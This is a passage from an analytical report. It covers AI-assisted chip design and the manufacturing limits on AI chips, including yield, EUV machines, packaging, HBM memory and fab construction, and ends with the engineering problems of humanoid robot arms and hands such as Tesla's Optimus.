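In the second task, the model wrote a core from written requirements and templates that specified how it should connect to the rest of the system. The two tasks produced 9,881 scored runs. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores when improving existing code, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All five models scored higher when they designed a core from requirements than when they modified the original.

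OpenAI explains the second result by saying that the new cores could leave out features of the originals, such as extra instructions and performance counters, that did little for speed on the test programs. This weakens the case for starting from scratch, since a customer might still need those features. OpenAI also says that a more realistic test would require them, limit the area more tightly and check timing after physical synthesis.

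The area limit is very loose. A company that sells millions of small processors would be unlikely to accept one 16 times as large for some extra speed. The scoring also mixes quality with reliability. A model that always scores 0.5 gets the same average as one that scores 1.0 half the time and fails the rest of the time. An engineer who can detect failures would prefer the second model and keep only its good designs. The test is therefore better evidence that newer models are improving than it is of how much design time they save.

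### Designs made almost entirely by AI

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an AI system from Verkor, a chip design start-up, turned a 219-word list of requirements into a finished processor layout in 12 hours. The system first wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then built and tested each module. It then ran programs on the whole processor and compared the results with those from Spike, a reference simulator for the RISC-V instruction set. In one test, the processor wrongly continued with instructions it had fetched just after a jump. The system searched the recorded signals, traced the error to faulty logic for discarding those instructions and proposed a correction. Afterwards, it used timing reports to make the processor faster.

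The result, called VerCore, reached 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz Verkor had asked for. Krishna and colleagues compare its speed to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. VerCore's logic occupies 2,809 square micrometres, excluding caches, so about 285,000 copies of it would fit on an 800-square-millimetre die, roughly the largest a fab can print in one piece.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* compared the 12 hours Verkor's agent took to design VerCore with the 18 to 36 months a commercial chip takes, and called the difference orders of magnitude. But the commercial timeline covers a far larger design, thorough verification, and packaging, none of which VerCore required on that scale. Verkor also used a freely available academic model of a 7 nm process instead of a fab's design kit. No fab has made the processor, and Verkor had tested it only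 in simulation when Kundu described it in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. The company planned to show a version on an FPGA in July 2026.

The requirements mattered as much as the AI system. Without a limit on the average number of cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a much slower processor. When given a limit, it added a counter to its tests and checked its own work. A human engineer would probably have known to avoid a slow processor without being told, so some of the time AI saves in writing RTL may be spent on the specification instead.

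Two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, an AI accelerator from the start-up Architect Labs. The company says its AI system then produced and verified the design and wrote the firmware in under two weeks. Redwood runs on an FPGA at 250 MHz, according to Buntz (2026) in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*. The company estimates that a version made on Samsung's 8 nm process would be 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's small Jetson Orin Nano computer and use about 47% less power.

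Only the Nvidia half of that comparison was measured on a finished chip. Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* therefore calls the project a prototype and a projection. Running on an FPGA tests Redwood's logic, but not the custom chip's clock speed or power. Architect Labs reports 95% coverage for every block, whereas large chip companies usually want at least 98% functional coverage before tape-out.

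In June 2026, Architect Labs expected its AI-generated designs to tape out on advanced processes later that year, The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* reported. After Redwood's presentation in August, Tom's Hardware wrote that this design had not taped out. By Architect Labs' own count, its staff of about 18 have together taped out more than 80 production chips, so the small team has plenty of experience to draw on.

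### Where AI saves time and where it doesn't

The cases above cover different stages of chip design, and a better circuit is often easier to demonstrate than a shorter schedule.

| Stage | What AI has done | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | Found better policies for caches; people still set the goals | No clear saving |
| RTL and verification | Ran and corrected jobs overnight for Jalapeño | Shorter, by an unknown amount |
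| Arithmetic circuits | Saved area in Jalapeño and improved AMD's blocks | Mostly better circuits |
| Layout | Placed blocks and tuned settings | Some tasks shorter |
| Sign-off | Left the standard tools in place | No demonstrated saving |
| Masks, fabrication and packaging | Not part of these design projects | No demonstrated saving |
| Software for the finished chip | Wrote and tuned programs for Jalapeño | Shorter |

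Architecture is difficult to automate, but AI can do some of it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built ArchAgent to invent rules for which data a processor should remove from a full cache. In two days it found a rule that improved instructions per cycle by 5.3% over the previous best on records of Google's multi-core workloads. On an older single-core benchmark that many researchers had already worked on, it took 18 days to beat the previous best by 0.9%. One of the researchers, Sagar Karandikar, told Tom's Hardware that people still supplied much of the guidance and the new ideas.

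In layout, AI has a longer commercial record. Synopsys says that customers have completed more than 100 production tape-outs with DSO.ai, which searches for good settings for its design tools. It also reports that productivity more than tripled and power fell by up to 25%, although these figures come from the seller. Markov gave a smaller example. Engineers often describe a chip's power network in ordinary language, and someone has to turn the description into exact instructions for a tool. With AI, that step takes a couple of hours instead of a couple of days, but an engineer still has to check the output.

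After tape-out, AI may have helped Jalapeño most visibly in software. Each new family of models needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out its calculations on the chip. OpenAI used Codex to get three open-weight models running fast within two months, none of which were in its original production plan. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts, though the whole model did not speed up by that much. OpenAI gave the chip predictable rules for moving data, partly so that AI could program it.

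Even with faster design, OpenAI may not produce a new chip every nine months. Ho told Tom's Hardware that future tape-outs will depend on how mature the underlying technologies are, and he doubted that the team would repeat the fast schedule back to back. He said a chip that was only 2% better than its predecessor would not be "worth it to change a fleet". The company still has to pay for masks, production and installation.

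The second generation was approaching tape-out when Ho gave the interview. It may use TSMC's A16 process, which delivers power through the back of the chip, according to supply-chain sources cited in *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026). OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the sources are right, the team will depend on TSMC's new design rules, just as Intel's early customers depended on the rules for 18A. AI agents that finish a layout overnight may then have to redo it when the rules change.

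## Making enough chips: factories, machines, packaging and memory

Even if a chip takes nine months to design instead of two years, it still needs a fab that can make it reliably. Volume production then requires enough wafers, memory and packaging, all of which were scarce in 2026.

### Yield

Wafers pick up defects as they pass through hundreds of manufacturing steps. A speck of dust can break a wire or join two that should be separate, and one such fault in the wrong place can ruin a chip. If defects land at random, the yield is

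Y = e^(−A·D)

A is the chip's area in square centimetres, D is the average number of defects per square centimetre, and e is about 2.718. A·D is therefore the average number of defects per chip, and the formula gives the chance that a chip has none.

An AI processor die can measure 8 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², such a die has 0.8 defects on average, and the yield is e^(−0.8), or 45%. At 0.5 defects per cm², it has four on average, and the yield drops to 2%. The costs in the table assume 60 large dies per wafer and a price of $20,000 per wafer, Epoch AI's middle estimate for TSMC's 3 nm process.

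| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die | Good large dies per wafer | Wafer cost per good large die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% | 1 | $18,200 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 12 | $1,650 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 27 | $740 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 40 | $500 |

A phone processor measures roughly 1 cm², so a phone maker can use a new process long before it suits a large AI chip. TSMC's 3 nm process began earning revenue in 2023, mostly from phones and PCs, and most of the main AI processors moved to it only in 2026, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

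Designers can also split a large chip into smaller dies. At 0.1 defects per cm², 82% of 2 cm² dies work, so a manufacturer that tests the dies and packages only the good ones can use 82% of the silicon instead of 45%. Packaging failures reduce some of this gain because they can destroy good dies and the memory attached to them.

The formula somewhat underestimates the share of usable chips. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched, and many large chips have spare circuits or can work with a faulty section switched off.

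### Intel's 10 nm process and the development of EUV

Engineers lower the defect rate by tracing faults to particular steps and correcting them, which can take years. Intel's 14 nm chips went on sale in 2014, and on its usual two-year schedule, 10 nm chips would have followed in 2016. In 2015 Intel moved the date to the second half of 2017. In April 2018, with yields still too low, it postponed volume production to 2019. Laptops with 10 nm processors became widely available late that year, and Intel's main 10 nm server chips followed in 2021.

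For its 10 nm process, Intel wanted 2.7 times as many transistors per unit of area as on its 14 nm process, but EUV machines were not ready. Its older machines could not print such fine lines in one exposure, so Intel had to divide some layers into four or more exposures. Each exposure has to line up with the earlier ones and adds etching and cleaning steps that can cause defects. The delay to 10 nm also held up new processor designs, because Intel had laid them out for that process. Intel eventually adapted one of its new cores to the 14 nm process and launched it in 2021.

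EUV machines avoid most of these repeated exposures by using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm instead of 193 nm. But air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten mirrors, and the source must be very bright. It fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a plasma that emits EUV light.

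Researchers in Japan printed the first patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s. An industry group led by Intel began funding work at US national laboratories in 1997, and ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006. Around 2010, the light source produced only about 10 watts, while volume production needed about 250. Chip makers began volume production with EUV in 2018 and 2019, more than 30 years after the first experiments.

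The next version, High-NA EUV, prints finer detail by collecting light over a wider angle. ASML delivered the first machine to Intel at the end of 2023. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using the technology for some of its Panther Lake processors, with yields matching those of ordinary EUV machines. TSMC does not plan to use it in production until 2030 or 2031. A High-NA machine costs about $400 million, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, wants to wait until the technology is mature and pays for itself.

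TSMC had its own yield trouble with the first version of its 3 nm process, which was also expensive for the density it offered. Chiam and colleagues report that customers adopted the process more widely after TSMC released a version with less demanding dimensions and far fewer EUV layers.

### The scarcest part sets the output

Since an AI processor needs HBM and advanced packaging as well as logic dies, the number of finished chips is the smallest of three quantities:

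- logic dies ÷ logic dies per chip
- HBM stacks ÷ HBM stacks per chip
- chips that the packaging lines can assemble

Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Suppose Nvidia can get 2 million good dies, 6 million HBM stacks and enough packaging for 900,000 chips. The dies would be enough for 1 million chips, but the memory for only 750,000. Doubling the packaging capacity would not add any chips, while 10% more memory would add 75,000.

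The parts also have different lead times. Epoch AI first assumed that logic was produced 16 weeks before shipment and packaging was done 8 weeks before. It now counts from the wafer's completion and assumes 10 weeks for logic, within a range of 8 to 14. The wafer spends three to four months in the fab before that, so a customer who orders more chips waits about five to six months, even if every supplier has spare capacity.

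### From packaging to memory to logic

Packaging was the first of the three to limit AI chip production. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC responded by quickly expanding capacity. Epoch AI collected the capac figures for 2023 to 2026 from industry analysts, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives the target for 2027.

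| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |
| 2027 (target) | 227,000 |

Packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, which shows that it can expand much faster than wafer production. TSMC can also send some of the work to other packaging companies, and some Google and Amazon chips use an alternative from Intel.

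Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. The four designers' share of the world's HBM jumped in the first quarter and kept rising, because new US export controls had closed the Chinese market and each AI chip now carried more memory. Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. By the end of the year, memory made up about two-thirds of what the four companies spent on chip components.

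The supply of advanced logic was much less tight. In Epoch AI's later analysis, the four designers' share of CoWoS falls from over 90% to 80–85% after the expansion, while their share of advanced logic hardly changes, from about 12% to 11%. These estimates rest on many assumptions, because companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell or how much memory they hold in stock, but errors in those assumptions are far too small to explain the difference between 12% and 80% or more.

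HBM production is hard to expand because each bit needs about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and the ratio is approaching four with the generation introduced in 2026. Manufacturers also have to stack the dies. If each die joins the stack successfully 98% of the time, 85% of eight-die stacks work, but only 78% of twelve-die stacks do. Suppliers also struggle to reach the higher speeds Nvidia wants at acceptable yields.

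By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered logic wafers the main bottleneck and memory the second, while the packaging shortage was easing. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3 nm process, as do many of the general-purpose processors and network chips installed beside them. TSMC was planning its packaging capacity around the number of wafers it could make, since packaging lines can't run without dies.

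Packaging soon became harder. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of all three. In October, Wei said that CoWoS supply still fell short despite large increases every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. Testing had also become slower. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and a Rubin chip could take up to seven times as long, so the same test equipment handles fewer chips.

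Memory is also still in short supply. SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, warned in October 2026 that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). A single bottleneck is therefore hard to name for late 2026, and a company that secures more of one part will probably soon run short of another.

### How AI chips outgrew the fabs

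For several years, AI chips multiplied much faster than the fabs that made them. TSMC said in October 2026 that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. AI designers got around this limit because they started with a small share of advanced logic and could outbid phone and PC makers for the rest. The remaining room for such growth can be called reallocation headroom:

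largest possible growth in AI wafers = growth in total wafers ÷ AI's present share

If AI uses 12% of wafers and the total does not grow, AI output can still increase 8.3-fold (1 ÷ 0.12) before it takes every wafer. Once AI uses half of the wafers, its output can only double.

The next table shows how quickly the headroom disappears if the number of wafers needed for AI chips doubles each year. The 8% column uses the upper end of TSMC's historical growth. The other column assumes 30% because advanced processes can grow faster, since TSMC concentrates its investment on them.

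| Year | AI share, total wafers growing 8% a year | AI share, total wafers growing 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 22% | 18% |
| 2 | 41% | 28% |
| 3 | 76% | 44% |
| 4 | Over 100% | 67% |
| 5 | Over 100% | Over 100% |

AI's share of wafers cannot exceed 100%, so its use of them would have to stop doubling in the fourth or fifth year. Much faster growth in total capacity would delay this limit by only about a year. Forecasts that extend the past growth of AI chips can leave out this limit.

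AI chips already have little room left to grow on TSMC's 3 nm lines by taking wafers from other products. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of the 3 nm wafers in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. If TSMC added no 3 nm capacity and AI took every wafer, AI output could grow about 1.7-fold from its 2026 level but only 1.16-fold from its 2027 level.

These shares are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%. Epoch AI compared the AI processors of four designers with all wafers from 3 to 5 nm, while Chiam and colleagues counted only 3 nm wafers and included the processors and network chips that surround AI processors in a data centre. Part of the jump from 12% to 60% therefore comes from the narrower range of wafers.

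Phones are the largest remaining source of 3 nm wafers for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to use about 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of them to AI would make about 700,000 more Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7, if the memory and packaging were also available. Moving 5% would make about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPUs.

AI chips could also use capacity on processes other than 3 nm. Phone makers are moving to 2 nm, where TSMC expects to more than double its capacity in 2027, and AI chip designers can later follow them. Older 5 nm lines also have room for AI chips. But moving a design to another process requires a new layout, so a company that runs out of 3 nm wafers can't simply send its files to a 5 nm fab.

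Memory makers also have limited room to shift production to HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of HBM demand for 2026. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about 20–27% of that demand. The researchers expected sales to fall by 10–15%, which would free even less, and believed memory makers had already planned for that fall.

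### How long a fab takes to build

When little existing capacity is left to reallocate, increasing output requires new capacity. A fab needs a cleanroom, a large hall with filtered air and very little vibration, before anyone can install machines. A shortage of cleanroom space limited TSMC's 3 nm expansion in 2026, and Chiam and colleagues expected the company to fall short of demand for two years.

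A large fab can have a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres and 2,000 machines. The machines have an average of 50 connections each for power, gases, chemicals and other supplies, or about 100,000 in total. Exyte, a company that has helped build close to 300 fabs, says building one takes about twice as long in the West as in Taiwan. Semiconductor Digest reported Exyte's figures for the US and Europe, and Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives the figure for Taiwan.

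A larger study found a smaller difference. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days (about 22 months) from the start of construction to the start of production. Fabs in Japan were the fastest over the whole period, averaging 584 days.

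| Place and period | Start of count | End of count | Months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, recent | Permitting and design | Handover | 19 | Exyte |
| Europe, recent | Permitting and design | First wafer production | 34 | Semiconductor Digest |
| US, recent | Permitting and design | First wafer production | 38 | Semiconductor Digest |
| Taiwan, 2010–2020 | Construction | Production | 21 | VerWey |
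| China, 2010–2020 | Construction | Production | 22 | VerWey |
| US, 2010–2020 | Construction | Production | 30 | VerWey |

Exyte's figure for Taiwan ends when the builder hands over the fab, but its figure for the United States runs until the fab can start producing wafers. Machines may be installed and adjusted between those two points. At TSMC's second fab in Arizona, the building was complete by October 2026, but TSMC did not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027, about nine to twelve months later. If a Taiwanese fab needs a similar time after handover, its total is 28 to 31 months, and the American fab takes only about a third longer.

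VerWey's count leaves out permitting and design, which could account for much of the eight-month difference between its American figure and Exyte's. The averages also include small and old-fashioned fabs, and the American one for 2010–2020 covers only 22 projects. They exclude extensions of existing fabs, which Samsung and TSMC often build. Both sources show that Taiwan builds faster, but "twice as fast" probably exaggerates the difference.

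Experience explains part of Taiwan's lead. Herbert Blaschitz, an Exyte executive, said that Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half the detail that Western ones contain, because the builders do the same work every day. Permits also take longer to get in the US, where a fab may need several kinds of permit for its chemicals and gases alone.

TSMC's latest plans are fast even by Taiwanese standards. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later, though it may have begun preparing the site earlier. TechInsights, a chip research firm, counts from the concept of a fab instead and allows five years to reach volume production.

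TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, when four or five used to be normal, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that the company plans to spend $60–64 billion in 2026 on new capacity and equipment. Many fabs will therefore need machines at about the same time.

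### ASML's machines

Every fab that prints with EUV has to buy the machines from ASML. In July 2026, ASML (2026) planned to make about 65 ordinary EUV machines that year and 30% more in 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) translated these plans into numbers of machines:

| Year | EUV machines, excluding High-NA | Increase |
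|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | – |
| 2026 | about 65 | 48% |
| 2027 | about 85 | 30% |
| 2028 | about 110 | 30% |

Three months later, ASML said that even this would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. It is looking for ways to make more machines in 2028, perhaps a dozen beyond the 110, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). ASML says its suppliers, including the optics maker Zeiss, are not the limiting factor. Its own assembly capacity is harder to expand. The first phase of its new campus in the Netherlands is not due until 2029, according to Jacob's *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (2026).

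Fabs keep their old machines, so the world's EUV capacity would grow every year even if ASML delivered the same number of machines each year. A shortage at ASML therefore limits how fast chip production can grow, but does not reduce current production.

Logic and memory makers compete for these machines, so one that goes to SK Hynix can help relieve the memory shortage but isn't available to TSMC for making logic chips. In the third quarter of 2026, memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue, and ASML expected its sales to them to rise by about 75% over the year.

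It is less clear how much ASML's shortfall will hold back TSMC, its top customer. TSMC said in July that it did not expect the supply of equipment to constrain its expansion. By then it had raised its estimate of the equipment it needed to 1.9 times the original figure. In October it described the supply as still tight. TSMC may get most of what it wants because it buys so much, in which case the shortage would fall mainly on smaller customers and newcomers.

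### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Even when customers want more chips than anyone can make, building quickly is risky for suppliers because they have to pay for a fab years before they know what demand it will meet. A large fab costs over $20 billion, and machines make up more than 80% of that. If the owner spreads $20 billion over five years, or $4 billion a year, and the fab can process 300,000 wafers a year, each wafer has to cover about $13,000 of the investment when the fab is full and nearly $27,000 when it is half empty. The higher figure is more than the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes TSMC charges for a 3 nm wafer.

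Memory makers faced this risk recently. In early 2023 the industry held 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025). The companies were losing money, and SemiWiki found that only Samsung invested more than it needed to maintain its existing plants. If companies had started more fabs then, those fabs could have been producing memory by 2025 or 2026. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* says the new plants now needed are still several years from opening.

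Machine makers are even more exposed to changes in demand. Suppose fabs expand their capacity by 20% one year and 10% the next. Chip production still grows in the second year, but the fabs need only about half as many new machines, so ASML could lose a large part of its orders.

Customers may also order more than they need when they fear a shortage. ASML now demands down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, called "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It is holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 while it checks whether customers will be ready for the machines and whether it can deliver them. TSMC sent a team to the United States to see whether its customers' customers have the data centres and electricity to use the chips. TSMC concluded that demand would still exceed supply, by a wider margin in 2027 than in 2026.

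By late October 2026, SK Hynix shares had fallen by just over half from their peak that year, partly because investors feared that spending on AI would slow. South Korea's central bank estimated that the country's exports could be as much as $100 billion below earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut their investment.

Caution is also profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%. IDC (2026), a market research firm, attributes the memory shortage mainly to AI demand but says the big producers have made it worse by deliberately holding back, putting profit before volume. HBM has only three large suppliers, so each can expect higher prices if the others hold back too. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this restraint comes from prudence and how much from market power.

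TSMC had less excuse for being surprised. The AI boom began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues point out that the company's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Some of the 3 nm shortage in 2026 therefore results from decisions TSMC made two or three years earlier.

### What can ease a shortage sooner

Existing fabs can often increase output before a new one opens, for example by improving yield, which is especially effective for large chips. If engineers reduce defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per cm², the yield of an 8 cm² die rises from 20% to 45%, and the same wafers give 2.2 times as many good dies. Halving defects again raises the yield only to 67%, so the gain shrinks as a process matures.

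Faster machines also help. ASML's next EUV model, due in early 2027, can process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the present one. If all 195 or so machines planned for 2027 and 2028 were the faster model, the added capacity would equal about 25 extra machines, more than the additional dozen ASML hopes to build. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in use, and its revenue from upgrades and service grew by 19% in the third quarter of 2026. An upgrade needs no new cleanroom, but it raises a fab's output only if lithography is the step limiting production.

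TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and moving some steps to other fabs with spare machines. Chiam and colleagues expected these measures to push its 3 nm lines above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. By the second quarter, TSMC could process 160,000–175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from TSMC's revenue that it shipped about 133,000 a month at the end of 2025. Capacity and shipments are slightly different measures, but the figures suggest growth of 20–30% in about half a year.

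Packaging machines used to arrive within three to six months but now take up to eight. To avoid further delay, TSMC has reportedly stopped bargaining over this year's equipment orders and accepted the existing prices. It has also agreed to buy silicon interposers, the wiring layers on which CoWoS places the dies, from the American chip maker GlobalFoundries, but production there will not increase until the first half of 2028.

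In the meantime, the chips go to customers willing to pay higher prices. TSMC was expected to raise its 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026, and it is considering charging customers up to 25% more in 2027 for some wafers beyond their agreed share. A phone maker may keep using an older processor for another year, while an AI company pays the extra. High prices also give customers a reason to try another supplier. Tesla has already split production of two of its chips between Samsung and TSMC.

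Prices do not always give manufacturers a reason to shift capacity to AI. Ordinary memory became so expensive in 2026 that its profit margins approached or passed those of HBM, which manufacturers had sold under earlier contracts. A memory maker could earn as much from a wafer of ordinary memory as from one of HBM, without the difficulty of stacking chips. Chiam and colleagues expected that AI companies would have to offer more for HBM in negotiations for 2027.

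Long contracts make it safer for suppliers to build. SK Hynix has sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity in advance, and increased its planned investment from about 30 trillion won in 2025 to at least 40 trillion in 2026. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and EUV machines. This would move much of the financial risk from SK Hynix to the customers, but the new lines would still need cleanrooms, and ASML takes more than a year to deliver an EUV machine.

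## Why robot bodies are hard to design and build in numbers

A humanoid robot needs only a handful of chips, but it also needs dozens of motors, gearboxes and sensors, which can't shrink the way transistors did. Transistors could shrink because a smaller one can still represent a 0 or a 1, but lifting a 10-kilogram box takes the same force however small the robot's parts are. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be for the loads people lift, so their price might eventually fall fourfold. Under Moore's law, chip makers got a fourfold gain every four years. Cheaper manufacturing could lower robot prices further, but only once the design works.

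### How one joint trades strength against speed and safety

A humanoid body has to be strong but light, and precise but able to withstand knocks. It needs a sense of touch, cooling for its motors, a battery that lasts a shift, and moving parts that survive millions of cycles. These requirements conflict in joints such as the elbow.

Suppose a robot holds a 5-kilogram load 0.35 metres from its elbow, with the forearm horizontal. The forearm and hand weigh 2 kilograms, centred 0.18 metres from the elbow. The joint then needs a torque, or turning force, of

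9.8 × (5 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.18) ≈ 21 newton-metres (N·m)

A motor small enough for an arm spins fast but produces little torque, so designers put a gearbox between the motor and the joint. At a gear ratio of 50, the joint gets 50 times the motor's torque at a fiftieth of its speed. The motor also stays cooler, because its heat grows with the square of the torque it produces. But anything that pushes the hand back also has to spin the motor, and the resistance this adds grows with the square of the gear ratio.

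The table assumes a motor that has a top speed of 4,000 turns a minute and a rotor inertia of 0.00005 kg·m², and that gives off 4 watts of heat when producing 0.21 N·m of torque. It ignores friction and the time the motor needs to speed up.

| Gear ratio | Motor torque | Heat while holding the load | Time to bend 90° | Extra mass felt at the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 N·m | 100 W | 0.08 s | 0.2 kg |
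| 50 | 0.42 N·m | 16 W | 0.19 s | 1 kg |
| 100 | 0.21 N·m | 4 W | 0.38 s | 4 kg |

At a gear ratio of 20, the arm is fast and gives way easily, but the motor produces 100 watts of heat while holding the load still. At 100, the motor stays cool, but the arm is slower and hits a person as if the hand weighed 4 kilograms more. A larger motor would allow a low ratio with less heat. But if it adds half a kilogram at the elbow, 0.3 metres from the shoulder, the shoulder needs another 1.5 N·m to hold the arm out and may need a larger motor too.

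Adding batteries lets a robot run longer, but their weight also increases the power it uses. Suppose a 70-kilogram robot draws 500 watts and runs for four hours on a 2-kilowatt-hour battery. A second battery adds about 10 kilograms. If power use rises in proportion to weight, the robot runs for seven hours instead of eight, and every leg joint has to support more weight.

Engineers cannot simply enlarge a small robot that works well. Brooks points out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that doubling all of a robot's dimensions multiplies its mass by eight, but multiplies the cross-section of its legs, which determines their strength, by only four. Legs that swing at the same speed carry eight times as much energy. The larger robot also has twice as far to fall, so toppling over releases 16 times as much energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized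 humanoid while it walks.

### Why hands are the hardest part

Engineers count a hand's degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways it can move. A door hinge has one. According to New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), Tesla's Optimus went from 11 per hand in its second generation to 22 in its third, and the third generation's two hands have 50 actuators in total. More degrees of freedom allow more kinds of grip but also mean more parts that can break. If each degree of freedom has a 99% chance of lasting a year, a pair of hands with 22 in total has an 80% chance of lasting the year without a fault, and a pair with 44 has a 64% chance.

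Twenty-five motors don't fit easily inside a hand, and they would be heavy at the end of the arm. Holding up half a kilogram of motors in the hand, 0.65 metres from the shoulder, takes 3.2 N·m of torque. Placing them near the elbow reduces this to 2 N·m. Tesla has put most of Optimus's hand actuators in the forearm. In October 2025 it told investors that the hand and forearm were the hardest part of the robot to engineer, according to GMT8 Press.

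Motors in a robot's forearm usually move its fingers through cables called tendons. Suppose a fingertip must press with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, at 8 centimetres from the knuckle. A tendon that passes 1 centimetre from the knuckle's axis has to pull eight times as hard, with 80 newtons. In a slimmer finger with room for only half a centimetre, the pull doubles to 160 newtons and the cable wears faster. Cables also stretch, and if the one in the thicker finger lengthens by a millimetre, the finger turns by about 6 degrees and its tip moves 8 millimetres, enough to miss a small screw.

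Gears inside the hand avoid the stretching, but they make it heavier, and their tiny teeth take the shock whenever a finger hits a table. Worn gears and touch sensors also can't repair themselves as skin does. Tesla is developing its own gears for Optimus and wants the fingers to survive millions of movements, according to Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* (2026).

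There is little public data on how long robot hands last. Particle News (2025) cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, in which a Tesla supply-chain source said Tesla's robot hands wore out after about six weeks of practice at sorting parcels and cost more than $6,000 each. A hand that closes every five seconds during an eight-hour day, five days a week, makes about 173,000 grasps in six weeks. To last five years at that pace, it would need to make about 7.5 million. Replacing both hands every six weeks would cost about $104,000 a year, for a robot that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has suggested could sell for around $20,000. The six-week figure comes from one unnamed source and concerns an older design, so newer hands may last much longer. But durability was still a problem in October 2026, when Musk said it would make no sense to sell a robot that breaks down within weeks.

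### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Problems with the hands had already disrupted Tesla's plans for 2025. Musk predicted about 10,000 robots that January, then set a goal of at least 5,000 in March. According to unnamed people cited by Sun (2025), Tesla cut the goal to 2,000 and then dropped it in the summer because staff warned that the robots would be of little use with those hands. TechSpot's *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges*, also citing unnamed sources, reported that finished bodies without hands or forearms piled up in the meantime.

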